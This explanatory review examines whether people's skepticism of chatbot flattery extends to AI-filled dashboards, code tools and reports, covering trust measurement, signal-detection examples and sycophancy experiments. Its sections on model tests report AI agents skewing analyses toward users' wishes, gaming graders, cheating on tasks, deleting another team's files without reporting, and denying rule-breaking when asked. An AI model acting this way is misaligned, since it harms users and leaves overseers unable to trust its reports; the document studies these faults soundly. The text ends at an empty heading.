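# Does skepticism toward chatbots carry over to dashboards, code tools and automated reports?

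## The question and how skepticism is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. Most people know these models as chatbots. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and compliment them, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, and many users say they discount the compliments. The same models also fill dashboards, write code and draft reports, where nothing on the screen looks like an attempt to please. The question is whether users are also skeptical of this output. The answer matters for the oversight of AI, because much of that oversight falls to non-experts who see only the finished figure or document.

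A project manager might paste her plan for an office move into a chatbot and get a reply that begins with "great plan". She has seen it praise worse plans, so she discounts the compliment and reads on for anything useful. A few days later, her company's project software shows the move with a green health score of 87, produced by the same model that runs the chatbot. She drops the move from the agenda of the weekly meeting.

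The manager is invented, but software of this kind exists. ServiceNow's *Generate a project status report using AI*, a help page from March 2026, describes a language model that fills in a form with predictions of a project's health in schedule, cost, resources and scope, with a rationale for each. The project manager can edit the fields before submitting them. Once she publishes the report, the health analysis appears as a column in the list of projects, where colleagues who never saw the form will read it. ServiceNow's page mentions no score out of 100, but Adobe's *Project Health overview* describes a trial feature that rates components such as overdue tasks and budget from 0 to 100 and averages them. An average of 75 or more is labeled "On Target". Two components at 90, one at 45 and one at 20 average about 61, which is labeled "At Risk". Neither Adobe's page nor the label makes clear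 whether a language model or an ordinary formula sets the component scores.

### One model behind several interfaces

The model takes in text and returns text, and the software around it determines what the user sees. A chat window shows the reply more or less unchanged. For a dashboard, a developer sends the model the project's records, an instruction, and a schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain and the type of each, such as a whole number for the score and a date for the deadline. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company enforces the schema while the model generates its answer, so the result always fits. In the example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the model receives a sentence about Alice and Bob going to a science fair on Friday and returns an event name, a date and a list of participants. Ordinary software then puts such fields into a table and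 colors a cell green. The schema guarantees that a score will be a whole number, but not that the number will be sensible for the project.

A code tool places the model's text in a program file and may run it, while a report tool places it in a document template. Companies sell the same model for all of these uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers can use that model through a programming interface, several cloud services and Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Its predecessor ran in chat apps, a design tool and Microsoft 365, according to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers, to outside developers and in the coding tool Codex, 9to5Mac reported.

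Chats, dashboards, code editors and written reports are interface genres, which are familiar types of presentation, each with its own expectations about who is speaking and how reliable it is. Both the genre and the content change between the manager's chat and the dashboard, since "great plan" is praise and 87 is a figure. The chatbot could have typed "health score: 87", and the dashboard could have shown "great plan" in a green cell. Most studies vary only one of the two, either by presenting the same claim in different ways or by comparing kinds of content within one interface, so each result explains only part of what the manager did.

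She may also have been right to believe the 87 more than the praise, because the score may be based on records of spending and overdue tasks, while the praise was based on whatever she had pasted in. Her greater trust in the score is a mistake only if she would have believed it just as readily had it been wrong. A researcher can't find that out just by measuring how much she trusts the software.

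### Trust, reliance and skepticism

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a feeling and an action, but research on how people work with machines separates the two. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Stated trust is what people report about a system in ratings. Reliance is acting on the system's output, and overreliance is acting on the output when it is wrong. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, as language models are for nearly everyone who uses them.

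People can report less trust in a model without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows, claim by claim, the evidence behind a model's answers about research papers. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model than they did with a plainer interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. Time pressure may explain part of this, since several participants edited little. The new interface may also have looked so open that people relied on it despite their doubts about the model. A questionnaire alone would have overstated how carefully these participants worked.

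Records of behavior have the opposite weakness, because they show visible checking but not private belief. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The rest count as accepting, but some of those users may have looked the matter up elsewhere, found the answer correct and carried on.

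Here, skepticism means a lower readiness to accept an output, whether the output is right or wrong. Discernment is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. A person can become much more skeptical without becoming any more discerning. In a parallel from news, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* that measures such as fact-checking and media literacy tips made people less likely to hold false beliefs but also more doubtful of accurate information.

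Two more terms describe what may happen at the dashboard. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, so that a person follows wrong advice or misses a problem the system did not flag. It has long been a concern in cockpits and intensive care units. The manager misses a problem in this way if the move is in trouble and she never looks because the cell is green. Perceived objectivity is the impression that an output is neutral and free of motive, whether or not it is. Vendors sometimes encourage this impression. Oracle's *Project Summary* calls the project summaries that its language model writes "objective, concise, and based strictly on the report data".

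### A worked example

Signal detection theory, a method from engineering and the psychology of perception, separates skepticism from discernment with two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to the taking of advice. The hit rate, HR, is the share of right outputs that a person accepts. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

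$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(HR) + z(FAR)\,]$$

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. The first number, d′, measures discernment, and it is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The second, c, measures skepticism. It is negative for a person who leans toward accepting and positive for one who leans toward rejecting.

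Suppose that a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and that three people review them.

| Reader | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.80 | −1.24 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.80 | −0.27 | 20 + 9 = 29 |
| C | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2.49 | −0.40 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

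B is clearly more skeptical than A and no more discerning. B accepts seven fewer errors but rejects sixteen more good outputs, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 29. Accepting all 100 outputs unread would also produce 20 wrong decisions, so A does no better than that. With a d′ of 0.80, even the best possible choice of c leaves about 19.5 wrong decisions. Only C, who can tell good outputs from bad ones, does much better.

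More skepticism is therefore only sometimes better. If accepting a wrong output does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, B does less harm overall than A. If both mistakes are equally harmful, B does better when more than about 36 in 100 outputs are wrong, because B then makes fewer mistakes than A. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, defines overreliance as being more lenient than the stakes justify, and reflexive suspicion as being stricter than they justify.

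Simpler measures can mislead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of definitions a common rule that counts reliance as excessive when people accept outputs more often than the system is right. By this rule, A relies too much, accepting 92 of the 100 outputs. B accepts 69 and passes, despite having the worst record of the three. C accepts 80, exactly as many as are right, and also passes, but so would a person who picked 80 at random and made 32 wrong decisions on average.

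The method is imprecise when a study plants only a few errors. If it plants three and a reader catches them all, FAR is zero and d′ is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of missed errors and one to the number planted, which turns 0 of 3 into 0.5 of 4, or 12.5%. This makes d′ finite but still a rough estimate.

Real people can score well below A and B on discernment. Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted a person's own view, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, so these people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and also rejected too much advice. Their scores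 are not directly comparable with those of the three readers, because they cover only disagreements. Only one of the ten data sets used chatbot text; the other systems mostly gave a label or a probability.

### Three possible answers

Skepticism toward chatbots may be a general attitude toward language models, in which case it carries over to whatever else the models produce. It may instead depend on cues found only in chat, such as a compliment addressed to "you", and so not carry over. Or it may reverse, with people believing dashboards, code and reports more readily than they believe a chat.

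Evidence for carry-over has to be causal. Biswas and Lin note that trust is usually divided into dispositional, situational and learned trust, and a person who is suspicious by disposition will doubt both the chat and the dashboard without transferring doubt from one to the other. It would be evidence of carry-over if randomly chosen people saw the chatbot flatter bad work and then accepted fewer of the same model's dashboard figures than other participants did. If their acceptance fell in the chat but not on the dashboard, the cue account would be right, provided they knew that the same model supplied the dashboard. Without knowing that, they couldn't apply their doubts about the model to its figures.

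Reversal would mean that people accept the same claim, with the same chance of being wrong, more often from a dashboard than from a chat. They would also have to accept it more often from the dashboard than in plain text, because otherwise the gap might only reflect lower trust in chat. Whatever the result, a researcher would still need to measure separately how often people accept right outputs and wrong ones. Skepticism that carries over might turn the manager into reader B, who rejects good figures along with bad ones, and leave her no closer to reader C.

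No known study tracks the same people as they move from a chatbot that praises them to another interface running on the same model. In a partly comparable study, Figliè and colleagues gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or a conventional dashboard, both drawing on the same year of synthetic factory data. They then asked the managers how willing they would be to rely on the output alone. The two groups did not differ reliably. The estimate slightly favored the dashboard, but the margin of error allowed a modest preference for either interface. However, the dashboard contained no AI, neither interface offered praise, and each manager used only one of them. The study also measured only intentions and did not record which outputs the managers went on to accept.

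A companion study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), found that participants who lacked confidence in the chatbot tended to blame the system for being opaque or possibly inconsistent, while those who lacked confidence in the dashboard often blamed their own unfamiliarity with it or lack of skill. If people react the same way when a language model supplies the dashboard's figures, a manager puzzled by a score of 87 may assume she doesn't understand it and leave it unchecked.

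## Tests of models: do the faults of chat recur in code and reports?

The manager has reason to doubt the 87 only if whatever led the chatbot to praise her plan also affects the score. A model that tends to flatter may also rate her project too highly, but the score may be sound if the praise came from an instruction that the chat product adds, such as a request to be encouraging. Researchers can test this without human participants by giving a model the same code or data many times, changing only what the request reveals about the user's wishes, and checking whether the answer changes.

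### Why a chatbot's faults can reach a dashboard

Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on human approval. People compare or rate its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text) to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, so this training can reward agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes the agreeableness of chatbots partly to this training. It cites tests of seven model families in which the models went along with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. A company that builds a dashboard on the same model gets the same weights, and therefore the same tendency to agree.

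It is less clear what the tendency would look like on a dashboard. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with a false claim, praising too much or withholding criticism. A dashboard has little room for praise, but a model could still withhold criticism by giving a troubled project a high score. A model may also have one of these faults without the others.

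Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models for coding and other tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this teaches a model to do what it expects the grader to reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and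 the second 9%. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe any product on sale.

Højmark and colleagues add that this behavior can depend on context. A model might do what satisfies users in ordinary chat, and what a grader would reward in tasks that resemble its training. A code tool could then seek approval as a chatbot does, but by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Someone who had learned to discount a chatbot's compliments would not find that warning sign in the code.

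The software around the model can strengthen or weaken such faults. Developers give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, in which they might ask for blunt criticism or mention what the company hopes to hear. They can also have ordinary code do a step instead of the model. If a fixed formula calculates the health score from overdue tasks, the model can't change the calculation, but it can still influence the score if it selects which tasks count as overdue.

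Checks can correct some errors afterward. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a program for running code. An agent can try dozens of analyses and report the most striking one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) presents a method that replays the agent's work to estimate how selectively it reports, then corrects the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Some agents are cautious about selective reporting without being told to be, but the paper finds that this caution gives no statistical guarantee.

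### Code reviews and data analyses

Developers usually describe their changes when they submit code for review, which gives a model an opinion to agree with. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) shows that carefully worded descriptions can get known security flaws past automated reviewers. But a description written to mislead puts more pressure on a model than a developer's honest opinion of her own work. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) is closer to the manager's situation. It examines how well models find design problems in code after a user has called it clean, and whether prompting them to reason from evidence helps. As far as its authors know, it is the first systematic study of that question, so code review remains one of the less certain cases.

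Researchers have tested data analysis more thoroughly. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They had built the correct answer into the data: prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average rise of about 4.2% by the end of the period. One request said "I want to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two said "I want to show that" they do or do not. The researchers ran each request 15 or 30 times, also used a second version of the data, about shops, and collected 2,160 responses in total. The best models generally reported a larger effect when the user wanted to show a rise and a smaller one when the user wanted to show none. The drop in the second case was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and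 Grok-4, which were then among the newest models.

Allen and Peterson conclude that the models with the most accurate answers to the neutral request were often the most easily swayed. This ranking is less certain than the finding that the estimates shift. Their measure divides the change in each estimate by the neutral estimate. For an accurate model, the neutral estimate should be close to zero in the three unaffected departments, and dividing by a number near zero gives erratic results. One could also object that "I want to show" tells the model to argue one side. They answer that a helpful analyst may present the findings charitably but should leave the estimates alone. That seems right for a manager who sees only the final figure.

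A weaker hint can leave the result unchanged. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analyzed. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times. When the prompt introduced an anti-immigration view, the agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not change, whereas human researchers with that view had shifted their estimates.

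An explicit instruction to select supporting results had a much larger effect on Claude Code, raising the share of its verdicts that favored the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The estimates behind those verdicts hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for deciding when the estimates count as support. A written report from the same run would have misled its readers, but a dashboard showing only the estimates would have been nearly unaffected.

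*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a different result on much the same question. The researchers put a short statement of belief in each agent's system prompt and told every agent to analyze the data rigorously. Agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data to remove any real link narrowed the gap between the agents but did not close it. Opposing beliefs also produced different findings about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

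Study design may explain why these agents drifted and those of Alizadeh and colleagues did not. Miao and colleagues made each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents explored, and widened again when they chose. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at the estimates in aggregate, which leaves less room for selection to affect the result. The two teams also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

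Reviewers would seldom have caught the bias, because each analysis was defensible by itself and the bias lay in the choice among them. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. A product that added an automated reviewer of this kind would let most such analyses through.

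### Written reports

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, separated what a report concludes from how it sounds. They gave a model summaries of four kinds of statistical result, each with four kinds of instruction, and collected 30 reports for every combination. One instruction was neutral, one asked for complete honesty, one told the model to search persistently for support, and one told it to look only for flaws. A second model compared each report with the correct interpretation. The table gives the share of reports with a wrong conclusion.

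| Data | Neutral | Honest | Search for support | Look only for flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect due to another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

With the neutral and honest instructions, only 5 of 240 reports reached a wrong conclusion. The 100% in the table is hardly evidence of flattery, because most of those reports correctly declined to claim an effect. Their mistake was to present a small, inconclusive study as good evidence that there was no effect. The judging model rated only 5 of all 480 reports as more positive than the data allowed.

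Tone shifted far more often. When the data came from a large sample with no effect and the model was told to look for support, every conclusion was correct, but 90% of reports departed from a neutral tone. That tone would carry over into a written report but not into a dashboard that extracts only a number. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the judging model sometimes marked the same report both as wrong in its conclusion and as wrong only in tone.

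Balani and Panda also describe an earlier experiment by Asher and colleagues, in which two coding agents refused a direct request for significant results on the grounds that it was misconduct. But the agents did search for such results when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. A test that used only one wording could therefore have missed the fault.

### Cheating on tasks

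Agents can also satisfy a grader by cheating, which does not look like flattery. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

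The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both widely used models. Gray Swan gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, also made by Google, so the maker's name is a poor guide too. Someone who extends distrust from one chatbot to "AI" in general will be too suspicious of some products and too trusting of others.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often AI models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some attempts. The models did not always admit breaking the rules when researchers asked, so users can't rely on asking.

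Cheating also depends on what else an agent has seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when the cheat was labeled as rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% of agents cheated after seeing it. An interface that shows a model other agents' earlier work might bring out a fault that would rarely appear in a private chat with the same model.

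Users also report sycophancy from agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts, and a language model labeled 328 of them (9.1%) as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents are sycophantic without a count of trouble-free sessions.

### How much doubt should carry over

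If one part of a fault belongs to the model and another to the interface, a bad experience in chat should raise the manager's doubts about the dashboard, but by less than it raises her doubts about the chat. A simple model shows how much less. Let the true error rate of a product in interface *i* be

$$F_i = \mu_i + S + U_i$$

where μ is the error rate she expected in that interface, S is how much worse or better the model is everywhere, and U is the part specific to the interface. She never sees the chat's true error rate. She sees the rate among the answers she happens to check, which differs from it by chance:

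$$Y_{chat} = F_{chat} + e$$

If S, the two U's and e vary independently, S is the only thing that her observations in chat have in common with the dashboard. Her best linear prediction is then

$$\hat F_{dash} = \mu_{dash} + w\,(Y_{chat} - \mu_{chat}), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_U^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The weight w is the share of a user's surprise about the chatbot that she should apply to the dashboard. It equals the shared variance divided by the sum of the shared, specific and noise variances. With invented variances of 160, 160 and 80 squared percentage points, w is 160/400, or 0.4. Suppose she expected 20% of the chatbot's answers to be wrong and found that 40% were. The surprise is 20 points, so she should raise the error rate she expects of the dashboard by 8 points, for example from 10% to 18%.

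A noise variance of 80 is about what she would get from checking 26 answers when 30% are wrong. If she checked only six or seven, w would fall to about a quarter. Even checking thousands would not raise it above a half, because she can't learn about the part that is specific to the dashboard by using the chat. And if she had expected 40% from the start, the chat's errors would not have surprised her, so her estimate for the dashboard would not have changed.

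The 8-point increase also depends on her knowing that the same model runs both products. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does, and that a different model would share nothing with the chatbot, the increase should be 4 points. It should also be 4 if the dashboard's formulas and checks halve the effect of the shared fault. Excessive praise is evidence about the dashboard's errors only if models that praise too much also make more of those errors.

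To estimate the variances, researchers would have to run many models through the same tasks in both chat and dashboard form, several times each. The covariance of the two error rates across models would estimate the shared variance. Differences between repeated runs would measure the noise in the test, and the remaining variation in chat would be specific to chat. No such estimate seems to have been published. Gray Swan has somewhat similar data, since it scores the same model on several faults. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, has 18.6% for cheating and 17.0% for sycophancy. However, the estimate requires scores for the same fault in two interfaces.

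Researchers could also check whether the errors fall on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports such a check for commercial systems from different companies. On one set of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. The same comparison would show whether a model misjudges the same projects in chat and on the dashboard. Some overlap would arise because certain projects are hard to assess, so researchers would also need to test an unrelated model for comparison.

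## Experiments on praise from chatbots

People can carry skepticism over from a chat to a dashboard only if they are skeptical in the chat. The manager believes that she discounts a chatbot's praise, such as "great plan", and that this protects her. Experiments can test both beliefs by checking whether people notice sycophancy in a chatbot's replies, and whether noticing it changes what they think or do.

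Older research suggests that recognizing flattery may not be enough to resist it. Fogg and Nass found in 1997 that flattery from a computer has effects similar to those of flattery from a person, according to *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010) for the finding that flattery can keep influencing people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere. Chan and Sengupta explain this with dual attitudes, meaning that people can hold a considered, skeptical opinion of the flatterer alongside an automatic, warmer one. If the same is true of flattery from chatbots, the manager's claim that she discounts praise describes only her considered opinion.

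### Doubting motive and doubting competence

People can doubt an adviser's motives or its knowledge. A car buyer, for example, may believe that a salesman knows the cars well but distrust him because he earns a commission. Several of the experiments below measure the two doubts separately, using a questionnaire with one score for performance trust (belief in a source's capability) and another for moral trust (belief in its integrity).

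In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) draw on research into persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about how others try to influence them, to explain why compliments make readers doubt a speaker's motives. A reader usually accepts a single friendly signal, such as agreement, without much thought. When compliments are added to it, the friendliness can start to look like a strategy.

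A health score of 87 gives the manager no such signals. Nobody seems to be speaking, so she has no motive to question, and the exact figure may suggest a calculation that she has no reason to think faulty. If she decides that the chatbot says nice things to keep her happy, she has no obvious reason to doubt a column of figures, but if she decides that the model misjudges projects, she has reason to doubt it wherever it judges them. If people learn from praise only to doubt the chatbot's motives, they could become very skeptical of the chat and still believe the dashboard.

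### What users notice

People rely less on a chatbot when it blatantly agrees with them. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half could check their answers with ordinary ChatGPT and half with a version that agreed with whatever they had said. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

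Trust ratings also fell in the second group, but the fall was significant only among participants who learned the correct answers during the experiment. Some of them may have minded the errors more than the agreement. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because the model had given accurate answers instead of agreeable ones.

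Even here, 16 of the people who had the agreeable version and never learned the correct answers followed it on all three questions, though 15 of those 16 described its responses as neither reliable nor accurate. Because the model always agreed with them, following it left them with the answer they already had, just as ignoring it would have. The result therefore doesn't show that they gave in to a source they distrusted.

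Ordinary products flatter users more subtly, and people show little sign of discounting them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the ordinary assistant higher than the objective version on both trust (an average of 4.26 versus 3.73) and satisfaction (4.41 versus 3.76). Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, possibly because it was already quite sycophantic. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary assistant.

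People may prefer agreeable chatbots without thinking them more competent. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. They were more likely than others to say they chose it because they felt understood and the conversation was easy. People who picked the challenging AI more often cited objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives.

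Many users seem not to notice sycophancy, so when people say they discount a chatbot's praise, they can only mean the praise they noticed. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues write of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI" in a preprint that PsyPost describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Batista and Griffiths summarize that research as finding that brief conversations with agreeable models left participants more certain of their views and more inclined to rate themselves as intelligent and empathetic.

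### Distrust without protection

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how agreement affects people's judgment of their own conduct. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with a model about a real conflict from their past.

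Afterward, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or make amends. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received sycophantic replies and those who did not.

| Experiment | People | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
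| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect also appeared in messages to the other person in the conflict, where 75% of participants who received non-sycophantic chatbot replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

The second experiment comes closest to testing the manager's belief that her skepticism protects her. A model had written all the replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had. Those who thought an AI wrote them trusted the source less, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 points for integrity. Yet the sycophantic reply influenced them about as much as the others. With 801 people divided among four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in influence. The lower integrity score may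 also partly reflect a sense that integrity is out of place for a machine, rather than suspicion of flattery.

The first experiment compared warm replies with neutral, machine-like ones. Replies that took the participant's side were equally influential in either tone. Taking the participant's side raised moral trust less when the reply was warm, though this result only just reached significance. Removing the warmth therefore removes a reason for suspicion without reducing the influence.

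Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only echoed their views. Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity but did not vary it, so people who were easily persuaded may have rated everything as more objective. If the link is causal, dashboard users may also be more susceptible to flattering results, because vendors such as Oracle advertise dashboards as objective.

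These experiments probably overstate the harm of an ordinary agreeable reply, because the comparison replies disapproved of what the participant had done. The measured differences therefore combine the effects of being told "you were right" and being told "you were wrong". Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Warning labels

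Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warnings about sycophancy with 2,610 people who had been through a conflict, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the conflict over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw no warning, and each of the other three saw a different banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second also identified the chatbot as AI, then warned: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

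The plain AI label, the kind recent bills have focused on, had no detectable effect on any measure. The table gives the effects of the two explicit labels as Cohen's d, the difference from the no-label group in standard deviations (not to be confused with d′, the measure of discernment), with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|
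| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief of being in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The effects on trust and perceived objectivity are statistically significant but small. A d of −0.18 means the average person who saw the label scored at about the 43rd percentile of the group that did not. Moral trust fell somewhat more than performance trust, which would make sense if the warning mainly raised doubts about motive. Neither label made people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

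The last two rows show no reliable effect, and the researchers conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence. The evidence for this is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict than for the belief of being in the right. The longer label lowered perceived objectivity by a significant 0.11 and lowered this belief by nearly as much, 0.09, though the second effect is not significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest, and the confidence interval for the belief includes a benefit of 0.20, so the label may have helped a little. For willingness to repair the conflict, the interval for the longer label ends at 0.09, which rules out a benefit of 0.15.

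In live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran with a similar model, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations judging by the width of the confidence interval. Even if the label had a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations, it would undo only about a third of that effect.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, a label appeals to deliberate judgment, while sycophancy may work through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left unchanged. Second, people may accept that a chatbot misleads users in general but doubt that it misleads them personally. Third, a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which other studies have linked to greater reliance. They also cite work by Marvel and Ju, in which labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced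 in political discussions.

The wording of the labels also matters for the manager. They describe a conversational fault, in which the chatbot agrees with her and validates her, so she could believe them completely and still see no reason to doubt a health score.

### Agreement without compliments

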